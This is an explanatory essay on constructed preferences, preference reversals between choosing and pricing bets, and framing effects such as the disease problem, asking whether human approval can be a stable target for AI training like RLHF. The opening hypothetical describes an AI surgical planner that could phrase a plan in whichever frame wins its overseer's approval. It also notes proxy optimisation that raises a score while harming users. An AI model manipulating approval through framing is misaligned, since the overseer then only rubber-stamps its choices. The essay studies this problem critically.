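# Constructed preferences, framing effects and whether human approval is a stable target for AI

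## What it would mean for human approval to have a fixed content

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. Since about 1970, psychologists and economists have found that people's rankings often change with the wording of the question or the form the answer must take. Many psychologists have concluded that people construct some of their preferences while answering rather than retrieving them from memory. This matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial intelligence pursue what people want, because several of its methods and proposals use human approval as the target.

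Suppose the head of a hospital has an AI system that plans surgery, and has told it to carry out whatever plans she approves. The system proposes moving a group of patients to a newer operation. She approves if it writes that 90 percent of patients survive the operation, but refuses if it writes that 10 percent die. Both descriptions give the same facts, and she is sincere each time. The system could use the wording that gets her approval, but then it would be choosing the plan and she would only be signing it. It could try a third wording, but it would have no reason to trust her answer to that one more. Or it could try to work out what she would say if she saw both descriptions together, but that helps only if there is a single answer she would give.

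### Why approval became a target

Developers can train an AI system towards anything a computer can score, such as points in a game or minutes users spend on a website. Such a score is usually a proxy for something else, and a system that optimises hard for the proxy can raise it while making the real goal worse. For example, a website can gain minutes by making its users anxious. Much of what people care about has no score. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, says developers use preferences when no right answer exists, as when choosing the better of two poems, and links their use to the hope of optimising for "human values". But a quick verdict is also a proxy, since people approve of things they would reject after reading the small print. Some researchers have therefore aimed for reflective endorsement, which is what a person approves of after considering the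 relevant facts and her own earlier answers. Coherent extrapolated volition and approval-directed agents are two such proposals.

Current training relies on the quicker kind of approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid annotators compare or rate a model's answers. A second model, the reward model, learns from their judgments to predict which answer people would prefer, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that this assumes each annotator has a preference about the answers and that the rating task captures it.

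### Preference, elicitation and invariance

Someone who would take tea over coffee prefers tea. Economists usually also require a person's set of preferences to be complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two drinks, she prefers one or is indifferent. Transitive means that if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, she prefers tea to milk. General rules of consistent choice, such as transitivity, are called axioms. Elicitation is any procedure for getting a person to state or show a preference, such as offering a choice, asking for a price, collecting a rating, or handing over a form with one answer already ticked.

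Description invariance requires that equivalent descriptions of the options produce the same ranking. A shopper who satisfies it gives a yoghurt the same rank whether it is labelled "95 percent fat-free" or "5 percent fat". Each label is a frame, a feature of how a choice is presented that doesn't change the options or their outcomes. The hospital head's answers violate description invariance because they differ between the survival frame and the death frame.

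Procedure invariance likewise requires that different methods of eliciting a preference give the same answer. Someone who would choose the blue bicycle over the red one should also put a higher price on the blue one. The psychologist Paul Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, compares this to weighing two objects, where the heavier one is the same whether they are set against each other on a balance or weighed separately on a scale. Preferences often fail this test. In one problem Slovic reports, 67 percent of respondents chose the road safety programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other respondents saw the same two programmes with one figure missing, and filled in the figure that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4 percent of them would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

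To serve as a stable target for an AI system, approval would need to be reflective endorsement whose content stays the same across equivalent ways of asking for it. This is less demanding than consistency in everything a person says. The hospital head may answer carelessly, contradict herself and change her mind, and still supply a stable target, provided that she reaches the same judgment on reflection whichever wording she started with.

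### From a ranking already there to one made on the spot

Economic theory long assumed that a person has a complete and transitive ranking of her options before anybody asks about it. She chooses the highest-ranked option she can get, so her choices reveal the ranking. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences over gambles obey four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), then a single utility function can represent them. The function gives each outcome x a number u(x), and she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of p × u(x) over its outcomes, where p is the probability of each. The theorem also tacitly assumes invariance, meaning that the ranking does not change with how the question is asked. If it did, there would be no single ranking for the axioms to describe.

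Slovic argued that for many decisions people have no "master list" to read an answer from. He limited the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes, surgical treatments and environments. He illustrated three views of values with a joke about baseball umpires, borrowed from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, which represents the view that values exist, as body temperature does, and people report them as well as they can, perhaps with bias. The second calls them as they are, which represents the view that people know their values the way they know the multiplication table. The third says that the pitches "ain't nothing till I call them". Tversky and Thaler thought the research fitted the third umpire best, and Slovic agreed. A preference in his sense is a constructed preference, which the person assembles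 when the question comes, from whatever the question makes salient.

John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson have long studied how people might assemble their preferences. Their *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1986) describes a decision maker with a stock of strategies. The most thorough, weighted adding, multiplies an option's value on each attribute by the importance of that attribute and adds up the results. A lexicographic strategy takes whichever option is best on the most important attribute and ignores everything else. Elimination by aspects drops the options that fall below a cutoff on the most important attribute, then does the same with the next attribute, until one option is left. Satisficing accepts the first option that clears a cutoff on every attribute, so the order in which a person sees the options can determine which one they choose.

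A person can make different choices from the same facts depending on which decision strategy she uses. Suppose she scores two jobs out of ten on pay, commute and interest, and weights these attributes 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Job A scores 9, 3 and 4, and job B scores 7 on all three. With weighted adding, A totals 6.2 and B totals 7.0, so she takes B. With the lexicographic strategy, she takes A because it scores higher on pay, the attribute that matters most to her.

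People switch strategies, on this account, because thinking is costly. Payne and colleagues measured effort by counting elementary steps, such as reading a value or comparing two values. They measured accuracy by how much of the possible gain over random choice a strategy secured:

accuracy = (V_strategy − V_random) / (V_weighted adding − V_random)

Here V is the weighted total of the option each method picks. In computer simulations, when some attributes mattered far more than others, the lexicographic strategy reached about 90 percent accuracy with about 40 percent of the effort of weighted adding. When the weights were closer together, a strategy that ignored them could reach 89 percent with about half the effort. Tight time limits reversed the ranking. In one setting, weighted adding fell to an accuracy of about 0.2 because time ran out before it had processed every option, while elimination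 by aspects fell only from 0.69 to 0.56. In two experiments that recorded which pieces of information people looked at, people adapted in roughly the ways that worked best in the simulations.

The accuracy score assumes fixed weights, so this result is compatible with a person having a definite preference but failing to choose by it after taking a shortcut in a hurry. Later papers made a stronger claim. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1993), in *Constructive processes in decision making*, called the idea of a ready-made stock of strategies too restrictive, since people also build a strategy during the decision from what they notice. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, added that consumers often lack well-defined preferences because their capacity to process information is limited. If that is right, the method of asking can affect the weights as well as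 how people combine them. Asking for a price draws attention to money, while asking for a choice leads people to look for a reason they can defend, such as an option being best on the most important attribute.

### Three readings of an inconsistent answer

Under the noise reading, a fixed preference exists and answers scatter around it at random. RLHF has a version of this built in. Reward models commonly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, in which each answer has a score r and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

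P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

In this model, two options with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred. An option that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73 percent chance, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95 percent chance. The model can accommodate an annotator who contradicts herself, because with enough comparisons the random variation averages out and the scores remain. Economists have also used random choice to study preference reversals, in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on another. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) examine reversals on the assumption that preferences are probabilistic, and Collins and James (2015) combine random choice with an effect of the response method.

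On the mistake reading, people also have a fixed preference, but the method of asking pushes their answers away from it, and they would correct those answers when shown them. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, finds this view even in Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory, a founding text of behavioural economics. In a short paragraph, they assert without evidence that people normally correct such anomalies once they notice them. The economist Charles Plott later turned the idea into the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people with enough practice and incentive arrive at choices that reflect stable underlying preferences. Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, consider what this would mean for public surveys, whose odd results would then be errors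 in stating preferences and would not threaten the standard theory.

If people construct their preferences when asked, their answer isn't settled beforehand, and the method of asking supplies part of it. *Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) applied this to surveys that ask what a wetland or clean air is worth in dollars. It argued that survey designers should work like architects, building a defensible value, rather than like archaeologists, because there is no existing dollar value to uncover. *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) adopted the comparison and proposed a "building code" for the work.

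The readings make different predictions about what inconsistencies will look like, how practice and money will affect them, and how people will react when they see their own answers side by side.

| Reading | Direction of the inconsistencies | Effect of experience and higher stakes | Reaction to seeing the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Both ways, about equally often | They shrink as people take more care | People settle on the answer they give most often anyway |
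| Mistake | Mostly one way, set by the bias | They fade as people learn | People keep one answer and disown the other |
| Construction | Mostly one way, set by the method | They persist, or fade towards whatever the experience suggested | People are stuck, or settle differently depending on how they meet the conflict |

If people's answers shift consistently in one direction, that is evidence against random noise, but it does not show whether the shift is a mistake or the preference was constructed. The evidence against noise is also imperfect, because random error can lean to one side. For example, a person pricing a bet with a small chance of a large prize has more room to err upwards than downwards.

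When people's answers become more orderly with experience, they may have learned what they like, or only how the auction works. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, add that a market corrects only the errors that lose people money. A bidder who offers more than an object is worth to her but loses the auction has no reason to revise. They also describe "shaping", in which people move their valuations towards irrelevant prices they have just seen. An inconsistency may therefore disappear in a market because people followed the prices, without discovering any underlying preference. Persistent inconsistency is ambiguous too. *Preference Discovery*, an economics paper on how people learn their own tastes, argues that a wrong ranking can last a lifetime, especially for things a person seldom encounters.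 If so, a persistent inconsistency could still be a mistake about a real preference, but an AI system could hardly aim at a preference that a lifetime of choices never revealed.

People's reactions to seeing their own answers conflict come closest to reflective endorsement, but the evidence on these reactions may differ from case to case. In emails that Sugden published, Kahneman recalled that people who would not replace a lost theatre ticket often changed their minds after considering an equal loss of cash, while people who took the questions in the opposite order kept their first answer. He took this to mean that they recognised one answer as more truly theirs. He also recalled that people who saw their own conflicting answers about lives saved and lives lost were "dumbfounded". Both observations were informal. Sugden points out that Kahneman's view requires the judgment about which answer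 is the true one not to depend on the setting in which the person makes it. If the hospital head prefers her first answer when she reviews the matter on Monday and her second when a colleague raises it on Tuesday, her judgment about which answer is the true one is also unstable.

### Small bets and deep values

Many of the classic experiments use gambles for small sums, and a person who cannot price a gamble consistently may be clear that she does not want her patients to die. Gregory and colleagues insist that people strongly value many things without having a dollar figure in mind for them. They cite a study in which people judged how serious a death from each of 34 causes was, as a multiple of a standard loss to society. One group's standard was a loss of $1,000,000 and the other's was $10,000. The multiples barely differed. For a death from alcohol the averages were 0.91 and 0.89, and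 across all the causes the two groups' averages correlated at 0.94. Taken literally, the groups disagreed a hundredfold about what a death costs society, even though they compared the causes with one another in nearly the same way.

Constructed shifts in preference can also be short-lived. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that the changes people made to their preferences while reaching a decision had receded after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. This is consistent with people adjusting their preferences to reach a decision and then returning to their earlier ones.

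Unstable preferences over small bets are therefore weak evidence that someone's deeper values are unstable. But even stable values may not be enough to act on. In the study of deaths, people compared causes of death consistently but did not trade deaths against money at a consistent rate. A system needs that rate to choose between a safer operation and a cheaper one.

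## Bets that people choose one way and price the other

The best-studied violation of procedure invariance involves simple bets. An experimenter asks a person which of two bets of nearly equal value they would rather play, and later asks them to price each bet separately. Many people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other, which is called a preference reversal. Bets suit this test because their odds and prizes describe them completely, so people learn nothing new about them between the two questions.

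### One pair of bets

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs like this one:

- The P-bet gives a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1.
- The $-bet gives a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2.

A bet's expected value is the average amount it would pay over many plays. For the P-bet this is 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95, and for the $-bet it is 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94. Someone who cared only about the average would be nearly indifferent between them. Someone who dislikes risk should choose the P-bet and also price it higher.

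Suppose a woman chooses the P-bet over the $-bet, but says she would sell the P-bet for $3.90 and would want $7.50 for the $-bet. These prices are typical. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, people priced $-bets at $3.56 above their expected value on average, and P-bets at 7 cents below. If each bet is worth exactly as much to her as the price she gave, she must prefer the $-bet, because she prefers $7.50 to $3.90, and this contradicts her choice.

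A trader could exploit this. He starts with both bets and sells her the $-bet for $7.50, which is what she says it is worth. He then offers to swap it for the P-bet, and she agrees because she would rather play that one. He buys the P-bet back for $3.90. He now has both bets again, she has lost $3.60 without playing either, and he can start over. Economists call this a money pump. It works only if she will pay as much for a bet as she would demand to sell it. People usually demand more than they would pay, so a real trader would make less than $3.60 and might make nothing.

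### Students, casino players and doubtful economists

In the first experiment, 173 male students chose between hypothetical bets and, after about an hour of other work, named the lowest price they would accept for each one. They chose the P-bet about half the time, and in 83 percent of those cases they put the higher price on the $-bet. When they chose the $-bet, they put the higher price on the P-bet only 6 percent of the time. Indifference doesn't explain the reversals. On a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), students who chose the P-bet rated their preference at 3.10 on average when they later reversed it, and at 3.06 when they didn't.

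In a second experiment, people stated the highest price they would pay to play each bet. These buyers set much lower prices on $-bets than sellers had, and the reversal rate fell to 51 percent.

In the third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to prevent careless answers. Fourteen students played the bets on a roulette wheel and kept their winnings. They saw every pair three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last choice, which was binding. They then priced the bets under a rule that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964. The student names a selling price, and a spin of the wheel produces an offer. If the offer is at least as high as his price, he sells the bet for that amount. Otherwise he plays it. His best strategy is to name what the bet is worth to him, because his price determines only whether he sells, not how much he gets.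 If he asks $7 for a bet worth $4 to him, he will turn down an offer of $6 that he would have liked to take.

| Participants | Conditions | Priced the $-bet higher after choosing the P-bet | Priced the P-bet higher after choosing the $-bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students | Imaginary bets, selling prices | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students | Imaginary bets, buying prices | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students | Real bets, selling prices | 56% | 11% |
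| 44 casino players | Own money, selling prices | 81% | 10% |

Eleven of the fourteen students in the third experiment reversed at least once, and the experimenter interviewed all eleven. He pointed out the conflict and pressed them, more and more firmly, to resolve it. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after he explained the money pump. Two refused to change anything and insisted that their answers showed how they really felt. One student said he did not arrive at a valuation "quite the same way that I arrive at the preferable bet", and that he would not change his approach. Another said the worth of the $-bet changed when he saw it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something".

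Nine of the eleven students revised an answer, which fits the view that the reversals were mistakes. But the experimenter kept pressing until most of them gave in, and Lichtenstein and Slovic did not report whether the students changed their choices or their prices. If some changed the choice and others the price, they did not agree on which answer was the mistake.

The casino figures come from Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972). A professional dealer ran the game on the balcony of the Four Queens in Las Vegas, and each player bought 250 chips with their own money. Most chose 5-cent chips, but one player lost $82.75. Seven of the 44 players who finished a game worked as dealers.

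The casino players also judged losing bets, such as a $-bet with a 10 in 12 chance of winning 11 chips and a 2 in 12 chance of losing 97. The reversal ran the other way for these bets, as Lichtenstein and Slovic had predicted. When players chose the $-bet, they put the higher price on the P-bet 76 percent of the time, meaning that they would pay more to escape the bet they had chosen. This figure leaves out about a third of the losing pairs, mostly ones where a player gave one bet a positive price and the other a negative one. The result is evidence against the idea that gamblers ask high prices for winning bets because they enjoy playing and don't want to sell. Such gamblers would have asked high prices for the losing bets too, but these players put lower prices on the ones with large losses.

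In David Grether and Charles Plott's 1979 experiments, participants reversed after 56 percent of their P-bet choices when the questions were hypothetical, and after 70 percent when the money was real. Those playing for real money knew that the experimenters would draw one of their decisions at random and pay them by its outcome. According to Loomes and Pogrebna (2015), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Grether and Plott had supposed that the effect would disappear, or at least shrink a great deal, under stronger incentives and stricter controls.

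### Circular preferences or inflated prices

A person whose preferences go in a circle could choose one bet and price the other higher without misstating anything. Regret theory, which economists developed in the 1980s, allows this. It holds that people compare each outcome with what they would have got from the other option, and that large differences count disproportionately. A woman might then prefer the $-bet to $5 because she would hate to miss the $16, prefer $5 to the P-bet because the P-bet could leave her with a loss, and still prefer the P-bet to the $-bet. She would accurately price the $-bet above $5 and the P-bet below it, even though she would choose the P-bet over the $-bet.

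In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman published a way to tell whether a reversal came from circular preferences or bad prices. They looked at reversals in which a sure sum, fixed in advance, fell between the person's two prices, and at how the same person chose between that sum and each bet. If she priced the P-bet at $3.90 and the $-bet at $7.50, the sum might be $5. Her prices imply that she should take the $-bet over $5 and $5 over the P-bet. If she does, her prices match those choices, but her choices are circular because she also chose the P-bet over the $-bet. If she takes $5 over the $-bet, then $7.50 was too high a price for it. If she takes the P-bet over $5, then $3.90 was too low.

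| Choice between $5 and the $-bet | Choice between $5 and the P-bet | Source of the reversal | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-bet | $5 | Circular preferences | 10% |
| $5 | $5 | $-bet priced too high | 66% |
| $-bet | P-bet | P-bet priced too low | 6% |
| $5 | P-bet | Both prices wrong | 18% |

On these figures, 84 percent of reversals involved too high a price for the $-bet. Loomes and Pogrebna raise two doubts about this result. First, participants knew that their prices would only determine which bet they played, so they had no reason to get the amounts right as long as the order was correct. Second, a sum fixed in advance can miss the range in which a person's preferences are circular, which would make circularity look rarer than it is. But their own experiment, which tested many sums on each person, also led them to reject circular preferences as the main cause of reversals.

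"Too high" here means higher than the person's own choices imply. If someone insisted that her prices were right and her choices too cautious, these results could not prove her wrong.

### Why a question about money favours the big prize

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people price an attractive bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards. For the P-bet, they start at $4 and need to come down only a few cents. For the $-bet, they start at $16 and should come down by about $12, but they stop too soon. People choosing between the bets have no such starting point, since they can compare the two bets' odds directly.

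The more general idea, called scale compatibility, is that people give more weight to a feature of an option when it comes in the same units as the answer they have to give. A price is in dollars, so people pricing a bet favour prizes over probabilities. Lichtenstein and Slovic suspected that the same thing happens outside gambling, for instance when a jury sets damages and gives too much weight to the sum the injured person asked for.

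Their second experiment had already supported this. Across its 49 pairs, the P-bet was more popular when the $-bet carried the larger possible loss (a correlation of 0.82), but the size of the losses had no such effect on prices. The more the $-bet's prize exceeded the P-bet's, the more people priced the $-bet higher (0.55), while their choices hardly responded (−0.03). Random error around one underlying ranking would not produce this pattern.

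Alós-Ferrer, Jaudas and Ritschel (2021), in *Attentional shifts and preference reversals*, tracked the eye movements of 59 students as they judged 60 P-bets and 60 $-bets. One group named a selling price for each bet, and the other ranked the bets in sets of six. Annotators can likewise be asked to rate or rank AI answers. Both groups then chose between the bets in pairs. During the judging stage, the ratio of looks at prizes to looks at probabilities averaged 1.42 in the pricing group and 0.73 in the ranking group. Kim and colleagues (2012) had found a similar shift towards prizes, but they compared pricing only with choosing, and those tasks differ in more than whether people answer in money.

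The two groups also reversed in mostly opposite directions. Students who had named prices showed the usual pattern. They priced the $-bet higher in 47 percent of the cases where they chose the P-bet, and the P-bet higher in 5 percent of the cases where they chose the $-bet. For students who had ranked the bets, the corresponding figures were 9 percent and 46 percent. Removing money from the question made the usual reversal much less common, but people's rankings still did not fully match their choices.

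It is less clear how much of the overpricing comes from where people look. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used a separate set of choices to estimate what each bet was worth to a student, then compared that estimate with the price the student named. The more students looked at a $-bet, the more they overpriced it, but the effect was modest, and looking more at P-bets made no difference.

### How much random error can explain

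Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a simple version of the noise reading. Let p be the probability that someone truly prefers the P-bet, r the probability that she slips when choosing, and s the probability that she slips when pricing. She then chooses the P-bet and prices the $-bet higher with probability

p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s)

The first term covers people who prefer the P-bet but make a mistake when pricing, and the second covers people who prefer the $-bet but make a mistake when choosing. Similar formulas give the other three combinations of choice and price. To match the results of the three experiments, p(1 − p) would have to equal 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270. It can never exceed 0.25, so no value of p fits any of them.

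This test assumes that errors are equally likely whichever bet a person prefers. Newer accounts drop that assumption, and Loomes and Pogrebna use an invented example to show how much this matters. In it, 100 people value both bets at the same sum on average and are equally likely to choose either, but their feelings about the $-bet vary more from one occasion to the next. When offered a sure amount slightly above that sum, they take the $-bet instead 27 percent of the time, but the P-bet only 7 percent. The chance that one of them prefers the $-bet to the sure amount, the sure amount to the P-bet and the P-bet to the $-bet is 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or about 13 percent. The chance of the opposite cycle is 0.5 × 0.07 × 0.73, or about 3 percent. An experimenter would therefore see a strong bias towards the usual pattern even though these people have no such bias.

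Loomes and Pogrebna then tested whether noise of this kind was enough. At the University of Warwick, 184 people chose eight times between a 25 percent chance of £50 and an 80 percent chance of £12. They also chose between each bet and a range of sure amounts, four times for each amount, with all the questions in mixed order. Loomes and Pogrebna used these choices to work out the sure amount at which each person would take the bet half the time. Separately, each person stated a value for each bet four times by moving a slider. The instructions didn't mention prices, buying or selling, and the slider always started at zero, so a high starting position could not have pulled the answers up.

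When Loomes and Pogrebna used values inferred from people's choices, only 13 of the 184 people reversed, 12 of them in the usual direction. When they used the values people stated, 117 reversed in the usual direction and one in the other. Of those 117 people, 85 chose the P-bet all eight times, although it could never pay more than £12 and they valued the $-bet at more than that.

People's choices, then, look like a single ranking with some noise in it. The conflict appears when they have to state a value, and noise explains little of it. It would be natural to conclude that choices reveal the true preference and stated values distort it. Loomes and Pogrebna decline to do so, because once answers of every kind vary at random, it is harder to argue that one kind is true and the others biased. The ranking results of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues add some weight to their caution, since ranking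 and choosing disagreed even though neither asked for a sum of money. (Some of that disagreement could come from random slips in choosing.)

*Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals* (Collins and James, 2015) gives noise a larger role. In some rounds, its 60 participants stated values in dollars. In others, they started with a sum of cash and said what chance of winning a prize would persuade them to give up the cash. Usual reversals made up 45 percent of all comparisons with dollar answers and 17 percent with probability answers. Part of that drop comes from the design, because one of the five pairs of bets could not produce a usual reversal when people answered in probabilities. On the other four pairs, the rates were 43 and 21 percent.

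Collins and James fitted a model of random choice by the economist Pavlo Blavatskyy to each person's answers. For probability answers, its prediction of reversals in the usual direction, 23 percent of comparisons, was fairly close. For dollar answers, it predicted 21 percent in the usual direction and 20 percent in the other, but the actual figures were 45 and 3 percent. Noise can therefore account for roughly the number of reversals seen when people answer in probabilities, but the large excess in the usual direction appears only when they answer in dollars.

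They also estimated each person's appetite for risk under each method. People who took more risk under one method did not tend to take more under another, but those who were more erratic under one did tend to be more erratic under another. The answers were therefore a more reliable guide to how inconsistent a person was than to her attitude to risk.

### Whether practice uncovers a preference

Under Plott's discovered preference hypothesis, a reversal is a beginner's error that practice, feedback and real incentives should remove. He did not conclude from his experiments with Grether that people lack preferences.

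Cox and Grether (1996) replaced the usual pricing task with markets in which several people traded, and preference reversals became less common. A person who overprices a long shot in a market can lose money, whereas doing so on a laboratory questionnaire has no consequence.

Incentives alone don't remove reversals. They persisted in Grether and Plott's experiments when people played for real money, and casino players staking their own chips reversed about as often as students making hypothetical bets. Reversals also persisted at Warwick, where people saw the same bets dozens of times. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that none of these people got feedback on their pricing. The casino players saw whether they won or lost each bet, but nobody showed them that their prices contradicted their choices. The evidence against Plott is therefore stronger on incentives than on experience.

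Reversals can disappear without people having discovered what they prefer. Collins and James checked whether their participants ever valued a bet more highly than another with the same prize and better odds, which nobody has a good reason to do. When people answered in probabilities, they reversed less often but made this error more often. A market might likewise bring people's valuations into line with their choices without making those valuations more sensible, especially since traders can drift towards prices they have just seen. To support Plott, an experiment would need to show that people who start from different prices or train in different markets end up with the same preferences.

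### Reviewing the answers

Whether a person seems to like risk can also depend on whether they are choosing between bets or pricing them. In prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of decisions under risk, people's attitudes follow a fourfold pattern. They seek risk when they have a small chance of a gain or a large chance of a loss, and avoid it when they have a large chance of a gain or a small chance of a loss. This would explain why the same person buys both lottery tickets and insurance.

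In *The Fourfold Pattern of Risk Attitudes in Choice and Pricing Tasks*, Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund (2010) tested the pattern by both methods, using simple bets and real payments. In the pricing task, participants put a price on each bet under the Becker, DeGroot and Marschak rule. In the choice task, they chose between the bet and its expected value in cash. A 10 percent chance of $20 has an expected value of $2, so a person who prices it above $2, or turns down a sure $2 to play it, is seeking risk. The prices followed the fourfold pattern on average, but the choices did not.

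The difference appeared when the same people did both tasks, and it remained after participants had laid out all twelve of their answers and could change any of them. Harbaugh and colleagues suggest that pricing is the more complex task and that the extra mental effort makes anomalies worse. If so, the prices are the less trustworthy answers, which supports reading the difference as a mistake. But people who were only confused by a complicated procedure could have corrected their prices once they saw them next to their choices. Some may have missed the conflict because nobody pointed it out. Others may have noticed it and seen nothing to correct, like the two students who refused to revise their answers in 1971.

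## The disease problem and moral judgments that change with wording

People reverse their preferences between bets when an experimenter asks for a price instead of a choice. They can also reverse their preferences when only the description of the options changes, which violates description invariance. The best-known example concerns lives, so it is closer to the hospital head's decision than the bets are.

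### Six hundred lives described two ways

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The students had to choose between two programmes, treating the stated consequences as exact scientific estimates. One group read the consequences described as lives saved, and a second group read them described as deaths.

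| Wording | Certain programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people will be saved: chosen by 72% | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody: chosen by 28% |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 people will die: chosen by 22% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die: chosen by 78% |

If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so the two certain programmes are identical, and so are the two risky ones. Every programme leaves 200 survivors on average. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. Each student saw only one version, so none contradicted herself. But unless the two groups happened to be very different, many students would have chosen the other programme if they had seen the other version.

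### How prospect theory explains the reversal

In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which has a value of zero, rather than by the final total. The sentence about 200 people saved encourages readers to start from 600 deaths and count each survivor as a gain, while the sentence about 400 deaths encourages them to start from everyone being alive and count each death as a loss.

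A value function, v, gives the subjective worth of each gain or loss. It flattens out as the amounts grow, so the step from $10 to $20 feels bigger than the step from $110 to $120. It is also steeper for losses than for gains. Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, gives the version that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, with the values they estimated for a typical person:

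v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

Applied to the disease problem, with the probabilities taken at face value, the formula gives these results:

| Wording | Certain programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | v(200) = 106 | 1/3 × v(600) = 93 |
| Deaths | v(−400) = −439 | 2/3 × v(−600) = −418 |

The certain programme is better in the first row and the risky one in the second. This reversal comes from the curve, which makes three times as many survivors worth less than three times as much, and 600 deaths less than one and a half times as bad as 400. The number 2.25 represents loss aversion, people's tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains. It does not cause the reversal, because it multiplies both entries in the second row.

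Prospect theory has trouble with a small change to the problem. In 2010, Kühberger and Tanner gave 558 people similar choices about contaminated water, crops, fish and forests, and removed part of the risky option from some versions. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*, repeated the experiment with 1,119 people in China and confirmed the main findings. These are the shares who took the risky option in 2010:

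| What the risky option mentioned | Wording about gains | Wording about losses |
|---|---|---|
| Both possible outcomes | 30% | 61% |
| Only the chance of saving everything, or of losing everything | 52% | 48% |
| Only the chance of saving nothing, or of losing nothing | 23% | 78% |

Saving nobody has a value of zero in prospect theory, so deleting the words about a two-thirds chance of saving nobody should make no difference. In fact the framing effect disappeared. Zhou and colleagues favour fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people boil numbers down to a rough gist. When they read about lives saved, they compare "some will live" with "some will live or nobody will", and avoid the option that mentions nobody. When they read about deaths, they compare "some will die" with "some will die or nobody will", and now "nobody" is attractive. If the question doesn't mention it, the options have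 the same gist and people split about evenly. (The shortened versions leave readers to work out what happens otherwise, so they may not be fully equivalent to the original.)

In both theories, the wording helps determine the answer. In prospect theory, people have stable attitudes to gains and to losses, and the wording determines which attitude applies. In fuzzy-trace theory, the answer depends on which outcomes the question mentions. Neither theory requires people to have a ranking of the two programmes before someone describes them.

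### Wanting one answer without knowing which

Tversky and Kahneman wrote that someone with a definite preference "would wish their preferences to be independent of frame", but that people are often unsure how to resolve an inconsistency once they find it. They offered this as an observation and did not report an experiment that measured the wish.

Some conflicts are easy to resolve. In another of their problems, 150 people chose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of $1,000, and at the same time between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. Most (73 percent) took the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, these give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The two options they turned down give a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, which is better whatever happens. When 86 other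 people saw the combined options, all of them chose the better pair, which fits well with reading the first group's choice as a mistake.

In the disease problem, no pair of choices is better than another, and Tversky and Kahneman write that it is not obvious which of the two preferences a person should give up. They compare frames to viewpoints in a mountain range, where the peak that looks taller from one side can look shorter from the other. A hiker knows that at least one impression is wrong because the peaks have true heights, but there is no such independent standard for preferences.

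They suggest that a person who is stuck might ask what she will feel when the outcome arrives, instead of what she wants now. But they add that a frame can also change how an outcome feels. For example, a payment can bother someone less if she thinks of it as the cost of a benefit than if she thinks of it as a plain loss. The question also does little to help an official choosing for 600 strangers. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) reports that Kahneman later recalled Tversky trying the problem on public health officials, who reacted with "embarrassed silence" when they learned that their answers were inconsistent.

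### Smaller than in 1981, but hard to get rid of

The 1981 gap of 50 percentage points was unusually large. Kühberger's 1999 meta-analysis pooled the results of more than 40 similar experiments. In them, 63 percent of people chose the certain option when it was described as a gain and 41 percent when it was described as a loss, a gap of 22 points. DeKay and colleagues (2022) varied the subject, the numbers, the probabilities and the layout, and found an average gap of about 26 points.

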